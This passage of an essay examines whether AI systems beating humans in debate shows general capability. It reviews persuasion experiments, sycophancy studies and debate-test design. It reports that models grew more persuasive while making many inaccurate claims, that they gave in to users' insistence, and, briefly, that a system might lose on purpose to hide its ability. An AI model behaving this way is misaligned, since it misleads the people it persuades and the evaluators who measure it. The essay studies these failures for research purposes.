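The second experiment also handicapped some of the AI models by making them wait about 92 seconds and aim for about 51 words. In the first experiment, human debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write a reply of 54 words on average, while the AI produced 294 words in less than a second.

The models did not keep reliably to a word limit, so the researchers adjusted it every day according to this formula:

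next target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

Here E is the average length they wanted, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of conversations completed. If a model had averaged 57 words halfway through, its target for the second half would be (51 − 0.5 × 57) / 0.5, or 45 words, which would bring the overall average back to 51.

With limits on both speed and length, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. This tie with a restricted AI was the best result any human group achieved in the study. Because the researchers applied both limits together, they cannot say which mattered more.

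The researchers suspect that the advantage comes from the number of factual claims a persuader makes, whether or not the claims are accurate. The unrestricted AI made about 37 claims per conversation, and the restricted AI made about 12. Across the groups of people and models, those that made more claims were generally more persuasive. Listeners also rated the restricted AI's arguments as weaker than the unrestricted AI's and felt that they had learned less from it, but their ratings of how well it understood them fell by less.

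The number of claims cannot fully explain persuasiveness. The coached debaters' 54 per cent increase was only 1.6 claims. They still made fewer than five per conversation, yet they persuaded people as well as an AI that made 12. The number of claims also does not easily explain Salvi and colleagues' results. They told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, and it still did at least as well as human opponents who wrote more.

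Whether the tie or the defeat is the fair result depends on what the debate is meant to test. Someone who wants to know whether the AI reasons better than a debater could argue that typing speed should not count, much as a Go player might ask for a longer clock, while someone who wants to know what the AI can do would answer that thinking and writing quickly are part of its ability. Mr. Humman made the first argument when he conceded only that Assi was faster, but he had also lost to better moves, whereas the coached debaters held their own once the speed was equal.

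The chat program may also have slowed the people more than necessary. It blocked copying and pasting to keep them from using AI-generated text, and they could not type while waiting for a reply. Debaters who had spent hours on research therefore had to retype every prepared argument.

Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* (2026) quotes a commentary by Tom Stafford, a psychologist at the University of Sheffield, on the AI's reliance on information. He argues that if people need evidence before they change their minds, that is good news for human reasonableness. He also expects people to resist persuasion more outside a study that asks for 14 minutes of their attention. That may well reduce the AI's influence in everyday life, but the human persuaders in the study had equally attentive listeners and did worse than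 the AI.

### Did any one person do better than the AI?

According to the debate test, one person who wins consistently is enough, and a group average could fail to reveal that person. Hackenburg and colleagues looked for such a person by estimating the persuasiveness of everyone in the first two experiments. They made 318 estimates for 275 people, counting the coached debaters twice, before and after coaching. The highest estimate was 9.9 points, for a debater who had received the coaching, compared with the AI's average of 13.9.

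Each debater held only about 18 conversations in the first experiment, and a high score over so few is often luck. To produce these estimates, the researchers therefore moved each person's score towards the average of their group. This makes most of the estimates more accurate, but it would also make a truly exceptional debater look ordinary.

When the researchers repeated the analysis without this adjustment, three of the 318 estimates were significantly higher than the AI's. They point out that chance alone would have produced about 16. But that figure would be right only if all the persuaders were as good as the AI, and most were clearly worse, so chance should have produced fewer. The three may still have been lucky, and only a second series of conversations could show whether they were.

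Hackenburg and colleagues also calculate that a new persuader from any of the groups would have less than one chance in a thousand of being better than the AI. This calculation depends on how much people within a group differ. The estimated difference among the elite debaters was zero, so the researchers instead used a typical spread of 0.7 points from all the groups. A debater as good as the AI would be above the average by more than eight times that spread. Eighteen conversations per person are not enough to be sure that no such debater exists, but there is no sign of one in the study.

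Even so, an elite debater could still beat the AI in many individual contests. Suppose that a listener's rating typically varies by 20 points from one conversation to another for reasons unrelated to the persuader's skill. With a true lead of 4.6 points, the AI would move its listener further than the debater moved theirs in about 56 per cent of paired conversations. That is equivalent to an Elo lead of about 45 points, which is smaller than Deep Blue's over Kasparov. A debater could easily win five out of ten contests against the AI and conclude that they were equally good.

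## Does winning debates show that a system is generally capable?

An AI system that beats every human debater in front of judges whom everyone trusts may be generally capable, or it may just be very good at debating. Repeated losses are hard to interpret too, because the system may have had the better answer but conceded.

### Why debate might be a good sign

A debate can be about anything, whereas Deep Blue only had to play chess. A system that has to debate tax law, ocean tides and the causes of the First World War needs more than one narrow skill. To win on every topic, it would have to know a great deal, follow long chains of reasoning, notice mistakes and work out what its opponent believes. People need the same abilities for most other intellectual work.

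A human opponent can also look for the system's weaknesses, whereas a benchmark uses the same questions for every system. For example, a debater who suspects that a system reasons badly about probability can steer the argument towards probability and keep it there. If enough people try, someone should eventually find any serious gap in the system's abilities.

The system also cannot memorise its answers, as it could if questions from a published benchmark ended up in its training data, because it has to respond to what its opponent says during the debate. This is why Project Debater was better at opening statements than at rebuttals.

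These arguments apply to debates in which the opponent can raise any subject and press hard on it. The contests that AI has won so far were much less demanding. In the 2026 policy conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues ran, the persuaders were limited to ten policies that the elite debaters had picked in advance, and the listeners had no particular reason to try to win.

Even a debate with no restrictions tests only what a human opponent can ask about and check during the conversation. A system might explain convincingly how to run a chemistry laboratory without being able to run one. The opponent could set it a task, such as finding the mistake in a proof, and success would be evidence of ability, but the opponent could set the same task without a debate.

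### Altman's prediction

In October 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that he expected AI "to be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", and that this could lead to "some very strange outcomes" (Michael Lee, 2023, *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*). If Altman is right, AI systems will for a time win arguments against everyone without being superior to people in general intelligence, and anyone who relies on the debate test during that time will overrate them.

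The first half of Altman's prediction has largely come true, at least in writing, since in 2026 AI models persuaded strangers better than champion debaters did. Nobody can judge the second half, that this would happen "well before" superhuman general intelligence, until such intelligence arrives, and people disagree about what would count as its arrival. Superhuman general intelligence is also a higher standard than general capability, so a system could out-argue everyone and be generally capable without meeting it.

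A more direct way to check whether debate reveals general capability is to compare how persuasive systems are with how capable they are. If a developer can make a system much more persuasive without making it better at anything else, persuasion is a poor sign of general capability.

### More persuasive and less accurate

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied what makes a language model persuasive. The study appeared in Science in December 2025 (Petrova, 2025, *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*). The researchers had 76,977 British adults each discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a position before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with people who had not had a persuasive conversation.

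The researchers instructed the models in different ways, such as to tell stories or appeal to the listener's moral values. In the basic instruction, they asked the models only to be as persuasive as they could. The models were most persuasive when told to concentrate on facts and evidence. With that instruction, they moved listeners by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, 27 per cent more than the 8.3 points with the basic instruction.

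It also made some of the models less accurate. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation with this instruction and fewer than ten without it. The share that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 per cent, so the average conversation contained nine or ten inaccurate claims instead of about two. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70 to 56 per cent in one experiment and from 82 to 72 per cent in another. Another AI model with web search checked the claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers.

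The inaccurate claims were probably a by-product of making more claims, not the reason people changed their minds. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. According to Investor.bg's *АІ ботовете са станали плашещо добри в политическата пропаганда*, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson compares the models' method to the Gish gallop, a debating tactic of making more claims than the opponent can answer. At 25 claims in ten minutes, the opponent would have to answer one every 24 seconds.

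Listeners don't seem to filter out inaccurate claims. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese digest of a news feature in Science, describes a 45-year-old British woman who talked with Claude about tougher penalties for peaceful protesters who block roads. Her support for the penalties rose from 0 to 84.7 out of 100, though many of Claude's claims were inaccurate or false.

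Hackenburg, Tappin and their co-authors also found they could make a model more persuasive without making it more capable. They trained a second model to predict how much a reply would change a listener's mind. At each turn the first model drafted at least 12 replies, and the second model chose among them. With this help, a small version of Meta's Llama went from moving listeners by about 6 points to about 9, as much as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which had taken roughly 50 times as much computing power to train. The comparison somewhat overstates the small model's own persuasiveness, because the model choosing its replies was a version of GPT-4o.

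The results for unassisted models are harder to dismiss. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved listeners by 11.8 points and the August 2024 version by 8.6, although the two are thought to be the same size. The newer version was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which are probably much larger. Persuasiveness was a poor guide to which of these four models took the most resources to build or which was most accurate.

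The study does contain some evidence that general ability helps a persuader. When the researchers gave a range of models the same training for conversation, those built with ten times as much computing power moved listeners about 1.8 points further and were more accurate. But differences in training and instructions can easily hide this effect.

All of this concerns lay listeners reporting their own opinions. An expert judge with time to look things up would mark a debater down for nine inaccurate claims, so it would be harder for a system to win by making them. False positives are most likely when an audience votes on who was more convincing, which is how organisers have scored most contests so far.

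### Persuasion outside the experiments

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that success in these studies has not carried over to the real world. He accepts that the best models are more persuasive than the best people when researchers test them. But he finds no sign that such models are changing many minds, even though every political campaign and intelligence agency can now use them.

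His main example is the American midterm elections of November 2026. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90 per cent of this and lost badly. If the advertisements had produced a late swing that polls missed, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, but in key races the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points.

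This is weak evidence about how well an AI system debates. Republicans might have lost by more without the advertisements, and the polls could have been wrong for many other reasons. The advertisements were also unlike a debate. Open to Debate's *Are Political Deepfakes Parody or False Speech?* describes some from Georgia in which an AI-generated likeness of Senator Jon Ossoff received beauty treatments. They offered no argument that a viewer could answer.

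Tadepalli's other election example is much closer to the experiments. A few campaigns used chatbots to canvass voters by text message, and one reported that 1.7 per cent of the voters it targeted replied. Of those, 10 to 20 per cent kept talking to the chatbot for an hour or more. At those rates, texting 100,000 people would produce about 1,700 replies and between 170 and 340 long conversations. The chatbot evidently held some people's attention once they replied, but the campaign had trouble getting replies in the first place.

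Researchers at Yale had the same problem. According to Huxiu, they ran a Facebook advertisement offering people a dollar to talk about politics with an AI. It went to 8,000 people, and 73 of them had a conversation of at least two exchanges.

Tadepalli also points to foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT. OpenAI's first report on these covered five operations, none of which scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Some operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. The report dates from 2024, though, so the operations used much weaker models than the ones that beat champion debaters.

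He attributes the gap to the conditions of the studies. Participants volunteer to read long, detailed messages, which suggests that they do not hold their views very strongly. A door-to-door canvasser first has to persuade people to listen. The debate test has the same limitation, because an opponent who has agreed to a debate is already listening. An AI system could win every debate and still be unable to get people to listen, which is a large part of a canvasser's job.

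It is less clear how much this counts against the system's general capability. Most people also ignore text messages from human canvassers, and without a response rate for people texting the same voters, the 1.7 per cent does not show that the chatbot did worse. Reaching an audience also depends on already having its telephone numbers and its trust, and even a very intelligent system would not immediately have these.

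One could reply to Tadepalli that the most important AI persuasion may not require anyone to find an audience. Huxiu's writer observes that many people already turn to AI of their own accord, as he does when something is in the news. In October 2025, Altman told the economist Tyler Cowen that accidental persuasion by AI worried him more than an intentional takeover, according to the summary of the Conversations with Tyler episode *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*. If chatbots gradually changed the opinions of people who consult them every day, the change might not favour either party, and comparing polls with election results would miss it. Tadepalli's evidence therefore does not rule out such persuasion, though this does not show that it is happening.

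His broader point still holds despite this reply. Most of the tasks people care about have no clear score, so researchers measure a simplified version instead. Persuasion is a rare case in which they can compare the simplified version with the real task, and the results have been much less impressive outside the experiments. Inferring general capability from debates is a larger jump than inferring real-world persuasion from experiments, because it extends from one measured activity to most intellectual work.

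There may also be a limit to how far anyone can be persuaded. According to Huxiu, the Stanford sociologist Robb Willer thinks that people, after studying persuasion for thousands of years, may already be closer to that limit than to where they started. If so, a vastly more intelligent system might persuade only slightly better than today's models, and debates would not reveal how much more intelligent it was.

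### What the winners still get wrong

Good human advisers routinely stick to a sound judgement when the person they are advising would prefer a different one. Newer versions of the models that out-persuaded champion debaters still have trouble doing this.

Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, tested eight models with simulated users who press for the answer they want. In one scenario, a user anxious about a performance review tries to get the model to justify manipulating test data. Each conversation has five user messages and five replies, and another model judges whether the tested model flattered the user, slanted the evidence or gave in.

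| Model | Failed with ordinary instructions | Failed when told to put accuracy first |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.4% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 27.4% | 3.1% |

With ordinary instructions, the other six models each failed between 26 and 64 per cent of the 390 scenarios. The most common fault was abandoning a well-supported position because the user insisted, and nearly all the failures came after the first reply. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke sycophancy and, where they could, kept the ones that another model had already failed, so models probably fail less often in everyday use.

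The last column of the table makes these failures look less like a lack of ability, because a model that can hold its position once told to put accuracy first evidently knew the sound position. But even with instructions, the models only partly managed to be firm and kind at once, as people can be. When told to put accuracy first, Gemini's failure rate rose from 5.5 to 41.8 per cent in 110 other scenarios, which tested whether the model acknowledged the user's feelings and circumstances. A more carefully written instruction prevented most of these added failures, but Gemini still gave in to users in 24.9 per cent of the original scenarios.

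Models also have trouble telling people clearly that they are wrong. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), a study of several languages that included an experiment with 300 people, found that models obscure their disagreement with affirming phrases and indirect wording. It also links the way a model words its disagreement to how well it corrects people's beliefs. This weakness is odd in systems that can change a stranger's mind about government policy. The difference may be that the models in the persuasion experiments were told to win, whereas a chatbot normally has to help someone who may not want to be contradicted.

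The models may still be generally capable despite these failures, but someone who has watched a system win debates cannot safely assume that it will give sound advice.

### Beating a system that gives way

The same sycophancy can make a capable system lose a debate. If the system abandons correct answers when people object, a person can win with a worse argument or none.

In *Room to Reconsider*, Ook Lee (2026) tested how small open models respond when a user only expresses doubt. He gave them multiple-choice questions and answered each reply with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" One model, Qwen3-4B, got 66 per cent of 1,000 questions right at first. After the challenge, it could write up to 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words) before giving its final answer. It abandoned 13.6 per cent of its right answers and corrected 43.2 per cent of its wrong ones.

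That comes to about 90 right answers abandoned and 147 wrong ones corrected, so the challenge improved the model's accuracy overall. But a user would have been wrong to count each of these 237 changed answers as a victory. In 38 per cent of them the model's first answer was right, and in the rest the model found its own mistake, since the user had only expressed doubt.

Lee gives a rule for when doubt does more harm than good. If a model answers a share a of questions correctly, abandons a share k of those answers when challenged, and corrects a share c of the others, its accuracy changes by:

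(1 − a) × c − a × k

The change is positive only when a is less than c / (c + k), which for Qwen3-4B is about 76 per cent. A more capable system has more right answers to lose, so with the same k and c, a system that was right 95 per cent of the time would lose about 11 percentage points of accuracy if asked whether it was sure. But better systems may abandon a smaller share of their right answers. On an easier set of questions, where Qwen3-4B was right 86 per cent of the time, it abandoned only 3.6 per cent of its right answers.

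How a model responds to a challenge also depends heavily on how long it may think. When Lee limited Qwen3-4B's reply to 96 tokens, the model corrected only 12.3 per cent of its wrong answers, and its accuracy fell slightly. This may be why *Not One Belief* (2026), which tested short factual answers, found that challenges containing no argument turn right answers wrong without correcting wrong ones. The paper also cites earlier work in which ChatGPT often failed to defend a correct answer against invalid arguments, so a person could win a debate against a model that was right.

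Lee used models that run on a laptop. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven leading commercial models, mostly on short moral stories in which the model had to say whether an action was wrong. They had each model answer, added one line of disagreement from the user and asked again. They also repeated each conversation without the added line, because a model may change its answer anyway.

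How the user disagreed mattered as much as which model was answering. When the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often than in the comparison. When the user mildly questioned the answer without offering another, the difference was only about 5 points. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the difference was 13 points with the stated opinion and 22 with the mild question. Claude Opus 5 hardly changed its verdicts in either case. Two people who argue in different styles could therefore test the same systems and disagree about which ones they can beat.

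The models were easiest to sway on questions where their own answers varied from one attempt to the next. The confident opinion moved Claude Sonnet 5's verdicts by 25.5 points over all the stories, but by 91.7 points on the ten where its answers were least consistent. Debate organisers usually choose questions with strong arguments on both sides, and a system may be unusually easy to sway on those. No verdict on these stories was objectively correct, so a model that changed its verdict had not necessarily made a mistake. Huang and Zhang also tested arithmetic, where there is a right answer. One model recalculated and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without showing any working.

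Persistence also helps the user. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites several studies in which repeated objections overturned more answers. *SPINE* (2026) describes a simulated user who insisted that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors in the road. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that the sensors detect metal electromagnetically. It still held firmly to that explanation at the ninth turn but gave in at the twelfth.

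A model can also appear to concede while keeping its answer. OLMo-2 7B, another of the models Lee tested, began 80 per cent of its replies to a challenge by conceding something to the user, but abandoned only about 20 per cent of its right answers. A person who read only the opening concession would think they had won far more often than they had.

### Systems that do not try to win

A system may also lose on purpose, as in Hinton's "Volkswagen effect". People could not discover this by holding more debates, since the system could lose those too.

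A more ordinary reason is that developers often do not want an assistant to press its case. Pulipaka and colleagues treat it as a fault if a model keeps insisting on a course of action after the user has declined it, because the decision belongs to the user. Dropping the matter is sensible in an adviser, but in a debate it gives the opponent the last word. Developers can also decide which positions their models will not argue for, as Hackenburg and colleagues point out, and a model that refuses to defend its side loses the debate.

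An organiser could tell the system to argue as hard as it can, and experience with *FIGS* suggests that such instructions make a large difference. They would not help if the system were deliberately hiding its ability.

### How much should one result change a person's mind?

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability given new evidence, can combine these errors. As an invented example, suppose that before the test someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a system is generally capable, and that 95 per cent of generally capable systems would pass. How much a pass should change that 10 per cent estimate depends on what share of systems that are not generally capable would also pass.

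Imagine 1,000 systems, of which 100 are generally capable. Of those, 95 pass. If half of the other 900 also pass, there are 545 passes in all, and only 95 of them, or 17 per cent, belong to generally capable systems. If just 5 per cent of the others pass, there are 140 passes, and 68 per cent of them belong to generally capable systems. In general:

probability after a pass = p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

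Here p is the probability, before the test, that the system is generally capable, s is the share of generally capable systems that pass, and f is the share of other systems that pass. For a fail, 1 − s replaces s and 1 − f replaces f. The table also includes the case where sycophancy makes 40 per cent of generally capable systems fail, which lowers s to 60 per cent.

| Generally capable systems that pass | Other systems that pass | Probability after a pass | Probability after a fail |
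|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50% | 17% | 1% |
| 95% | 5% | 68% | 0.6% |
| 60% | 50% | 12% | 8% |
| 60% | 5% | 57% | 4% |

In the first row, a fail is much more informative than a pass, because it practically rules out general capability. In the third row, neither result changes the probability much. Somebody who started at 10 per cent ends up at 12 after a pass or 8 after a fail. Sycophancy would probably make some of the other systems fail too. If it reduced their pass rate from 50 to 30 per cent, a pass would raise the probability to 18 per cent, about as much as in the first row, but a fail would still leave it at 6.

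Nobody has measured what share of systems that are not generally capable would pass, and it would depend on the judge. The share could easily be high if a lay audience voted on who was more convincing, since instructions and special training can make a model more persuasive without making it better at other work. Judges who checked each claim would pass fewer of these systems. The share would also rise if developers started training systems specifically to win debates.

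Repeating the test may not help. If the results were independent, a second pass would raise the probability in the first row from 17 to 29 per cent. But a system that won the first debate by making more claims than its opponent could answer would probably win the second the same way.

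## How would the test have to be run?

Organisers can prevent some of these errors by choosing the debaters, questions, rules and judges carefully. They should write their choices down before the first debate, because a different rule can reverse the result, as it would have in Project Debater's 2019 contest.

### Who debates for people

A debate with one person shows only whether that person can beat the system. To test for general capability, the organisers need someone skilled in the subject of each debate, such as a chemist for a question about chemistry. To test for superintelligence, they need the best specialists they can find. Champion debaters were only slightly more persuasive than talented amateurs in the 2026 policy conversations, and Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better.

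An AI system may know twenty subjects well, which no single person does. A team of specialists removes the human side's disadvantage, but a system that loses to the team could still be better than each of its members.

People could also have help from AI. DeepDebater, the program that Roush and colleagues built for policy debate, lets a person give any of the speeches while the program gives the rest. A victory by such a pair is weak evidence of what people can do alone. A more informative test would pair the person with a copy of the system she is debating. If she contributes nothing, the pair should win about half its debates, so consistent wins would show that she adds something the system lacks.

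### Questions and sides

Whoever picks the topics can favour one debater. IBM picked the topic for Project Debater's contest with Harish Natarajan, and the elite debaters voted on theirs in 2026. A fairer test would have a neutral group draw questions at random from many fields and keep them secret until shortly before each debate. Questions with known answers are best for checking the judges, but they leave out subjects where nobody can check the answer.

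The debaters should not choose their sides either. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had four models debate 145 questions of opinion, many of them moral dilemmas. When models could pick a side after reading a description of a judge who disagreed with them, they often switched to the judge's side.

The result depended heavily on which side a debater was given. The judge, a weaker model, picked the same answer to a question about 85 per cent of the time, whichever debater defended it. A debater that always got the favoured side could therefore win about 85 per cent of debates without being any better than its opponent. The debating models were also more persuasive when they defended what they already believed.

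To cancel these advantages, each debater has to defend the favoured side equally often. Two models can debate every question twice and swap sides, since neither retains anything from the first debate. A person would remember the first debate and start the second knowing the system's best arguments. With people, it is better to debate each question once and have each debater defend the true answer in half of the debates.

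Speaking order matters too. When the models took turns, the judge favoured the second speaker in all but one pairing. In their 2026 experiment, Carro and colleagues avoided this by having both debaters write at the same time, so neither could see the other's statement until the next round. They also showed each debate to judges in both orders, in case people favour whichever statement they read first.

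### Speech, time and length

In a spoken debate, a pleasant voice may win votes, and a synthetic one may reveal which debater is the AI. The Next Platform proposed giving both debaters the same artificial face and voice, but it is easier to have them write. Human debaters may be less charming in writing, although studies cited by Hackenburg and colleagues found that political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than as text.

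Writing also lets an AI system produce far more than a person can, and the AI's lead over coached debaters disappeared in 2026 when the researchers limited the speed and length of its responses. The organisers should limit the number of words as well as the time, because competitive policy debaters respond to time limits by "spreading", or reading their evidence aloud at great speed. They could then repeat the test without these limits. If the system wins only without them, it owes its success to speed or volume.

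### Judges, instructions and practice

It is unclear how much it matters whether the judges know which debater is the AI. People in one study were more critical of arguments they believed came from an AI, but Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. The safest course is to hide the debaters' identities and ask each judge to guess which is the AI only after their last verdict, since asking earlier could influence later verdicts. Many will guess correctly, as about three in four people did when they debated GPT-4. The organisers can then check whether those judges voted differently from the rest.

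Several judges are better than one if they vote separately. When Carro and colleagues required panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to agree on a verdict, the panels' accuracy fell from 49 to 44 per cent.

The organisers should tell the system to argue as hard as it can and never concede, or it may give in out of sycophancy when the person hasn't earned the win. Carro and colleagues required their debaters to keep to one consistent line of argument, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise drift towards a shared position. With such an instruction, the test measures what the system can do when told to win, which may differ from how it behaves as an ordinary assistant.

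People also need time to practise against the same version of the system. Go players used KataGo for about three years before anyone exploited its weakness with rings of stones, so people's failure to find a weakness at the first attempt would show little. The developer must not update the system during the test, since that could remove a weakness somebody has just found.

### How many wins are enough?

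If a person debates an equally good opponent 20 times, there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, equally likely sequences of wins and losses. She wins 15 or more debates in 21,700 of them, so the chance of doing this by luck is about 2 per cent. That makes 15 out of 20 a reasonable standard for a single person, as long as she fixes the number of debates in advance. If she keeps going and remembers her best run, she has about a 25 per cent chance of winning five in a row at some point in 20 debates against an equal opponent.

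If 1,000 people equally matched with the system each debate it in a series of 20 debates, about 21 of them will win 15 or more by luck, so the winners must repeat the result. The chance that at least one person passes every series by luck is about 35 per cent after two series and below 1 per cent after three. The organisers could instead demand 19 wins in a single series, which an equally matched person would manage about once in 50,000 attempts. But somebody who wins 80 per cent of her debates on average would reach 19 only 7 per cent of the time, whereas she would win at least 15 in all three series about half the time.

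A small advantage takes many more debates to detect. If a person's true win rate is p, the number she needs is roughly:

n = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5))²

The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference when there is none to 5 per cent, counting mistakes in both directions. The 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, which statisticians call 80 per cent power.

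| True win rate | Chance of winning 15 or more of 20 | Debates needed to tell it from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | – |
| 60% | 13% | 194 |
| 70% | 42% | 47 |
| 80% | 80% | 20 |
| 90% | 99% | 10 |

Someone who wins 60 per cent of the time is clearly the better debater, but she would usually fail a test of 20 debates. Testing whether practice raises people's win rate from 50 to 60 per cent takes even more debates, because the organisers have to estimate both rates. They would need 389 debates with practice and 389 without, according to MRC CBU's *Sample sizes required per group for 80 power with a two-tailed test*.

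These calculations assume that the debates are independent. Twenty debates on the same question, won each time with the same argument, provide closer to one debate's worth of evidence than twenty. More debates also can't make up for a bad design. DeepDebater won 17 of 20 simulated rounds, and an evenly matched opponent would win that many only about once in 800 attempts, but no person was there to answer its objections.

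### Turning exam questions into debates

Cao and Zhao (2025), in *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need*, propose a way to compare AI models that solves several of these problems. They take existing multiple-choice exam questions and delete the wrong options. One model defends the official answer. The other is told that this answer is incorrect and has to invent and defend an alternative.

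A third model judges the debate without access to the official answer. After at least two rounds, it can name a winner or request another round. If it has not named a winner after five rounds, the defender of the official answer wins. Each pair of models debates every question twice, swapping sides, so this rule gives no model an overall advantage.

Cao and Zhao tried this in 5,500 debates, with 11 models and 50 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam. Each model took part in 1,000 debates. DeepSeek V3 won the most, 759, and Mistral 7B the fewest, 230. The ranking by wins was close to the ranking by ordinary exam scores, and no model moved by more than three places.

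To test the effect of memorised answers, the researchers trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the 50 questions, and its score rose from 50 to 82 per cent. But it won only 46 per cent of its debates against the original version. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 80 per cent on the exam without this training, won 72 per cent of its debates, so the trained model evidently debated worse than one would expect from its new score.

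Cao and Zhao also say that the training made the model a worse debater. The data do not establish this, because 46 wins in 100 debates could easily be chance if the two models were equally good. Against DeepSeek V3, the trained model won 16 per cent of debates and the original won 17 per cent.

Memorising the answers helped so little because the defender receives the official answer anyway, and the other debater has to argue against it. Telling both sides which answer to defend would give the same protection in a debate between a person and a system. The system could still repeat a full explanation it had memorised, so new questions are safer.

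The experiment also shows that the number of debates needed depends on the judge. Cao and Zhao had seven models judge the same four debaters in turn, and six of the seven produced the same ranking. The seventh, Mistral 7B, usually failed to give a verdict in the required form. But the debaters' win rates differed much less under the weaker judges. Mistral Large won 72 per cent of its debates when GPT-4o judged them and only 56 per cent when Llama 3.1 8B did. By the formula above, it would take about 40 debates to show that a win rate of 72 per cent is better than 50 per cent, and about 600 to show the same for 56 per cent.

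Cao and Zhao conclude that weak judges could assess even superintelligent debaters this way. They tested only models from 2025 or earlier, none of them far beyond what people can follow. Encouragingly, only one slight rock-paper-scissors cycle appeared among the 55 pairs of models, but nobody had trained any of these models to exploit another's weaknesses, as researchers trained a program to do against KataGo.

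### A complete design

Suppose a biologist claims that she can consistently beat a particular AI system. The organisers could test her claim as follows.

1. A neutral group writes 20 new questions, two in each of ten fields. Each has an answer that the group has confirmed and one plausible wrong answer. Thirty other people choose between the two answers without hearing any arguments, and the group replaces any question on which more than 20 of them agree.
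2. A computer gives the biologist the true answer in ten debates, chosen at random, and the system the true answer in the other ten. Both get the same sources and an hour to prepare.
3. They debate in writing for three rounds, with at most 150 words and 15 minutes per round. Each round's statements appear simultaneously. The organisers tell both debaters to argue as hard as they can and never concede.
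4. Before the test, the biologist spends a month practising on other questions against the same version of the system.
5. Seven people read each debate and vote separately on who argued better. They know neither the right answer nor which debater is the AI.
6. The system also debates a much weaker model on the same 20 questions, before new judges. If it wins fewer than 15 of these debates, the judges cannot recognise even a large difference in skill, and the organisers should find better ones.

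This adds up to 40 debates and 280 votes. A panel of seven is useful because individual judges are often wrong. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people who had followed a debate between AI systems picked the right answer 70.1 per cent of the time. If seven such people erred independently, the majority would be right about 87 per cent of the time. In practice, several of them may fall for the same misleading argument. Carro and colleagues' groups, which were smaller than seven, were right 62.5 per cent of the time when they voted, hardly more than the 61.3 per cent for individual judges.

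Suppose the biologist wins 16 debates, nine with the true answer and seven with the false one. The organisers then repeat the test with 20 new questions and new judges, and she wins 15. An equal would win 15 or more in both series only about once in 2,300 attempts. (This is even less likely if the true side has an advantage. If the truth wins 70 per cent of debates between equals, for example, the chance of passing one series falls from 2.1 to 1.3 per cent.) Her claim was correct, at least under these rules. The table shows what the organisers could conclude from this and other results.

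| Result | What they could conclude |
|---|---|
| She wins 15 or more in both series | She debates better than the system |
| She wins 15 or more in the first series only | She may have been lucky, or have a smaller advantage |
| She wins 6 to 14 in the first series | They may be equal, or either may be moderately better |
| The system wins 15 or more in both series | It debates better than she does |

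The third result is the hardest to interpret. It does not show that the two are equal, because a person whose true win rate is 60 per cent would get this result in about 87 per cent of attempts.

After the first result, the organisers should have the biologist debate other skilled people and other systems, in case she has only found a weakness like KataGo's. After the last result, they know the system is better than one biologist at one activity, but they need other evidence to call it generally capable.

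The organisers should also count her wins for true and false answers separately. If she won all ten debates in which she argued for the true answer and lost the other ten, the true answers were probably too easy to defend, and they need harder questions.

The organisers could test whether anyone can consistently win by inviting 1,000 challengers. The first series alone would require 20,000 debates and 140,000 votes. Suppose that no challenger passes two series. A person with a true win rate of 80 per cent would fail at least one of the two about 35 per cent of the time, so the organisers could easily have missed one such person. If there had been ten, at least one would almost certainly have passed both. The organisers could conclude that very few people similar to the challengers can beat the system that often, but not that nobody can.

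## What other evidence could show that a system is generally capable?

Even a carefully run debate cannot show whether an AI system can learn a new job, work reliably for a week or solve a problem that no expert has solved. Several people have proposed tests for abilities like these. In September 2026, a benchmark result started a public argument about whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was already AGI.

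### Picking the better reply

Julian Schrittwieser, an AI researcher who worked on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, proposed a "Strong Turing Test" in 2024. A questioner compares a person's reply with an AI system's and picks the better one. The system counts as AGI if the questioner picks its reply half of the time, and as superintelligent at 95 per cent. By the Elo formula, a 95 per cent win rate is a slightly smaller lead than KataGo has over the best human Go player.

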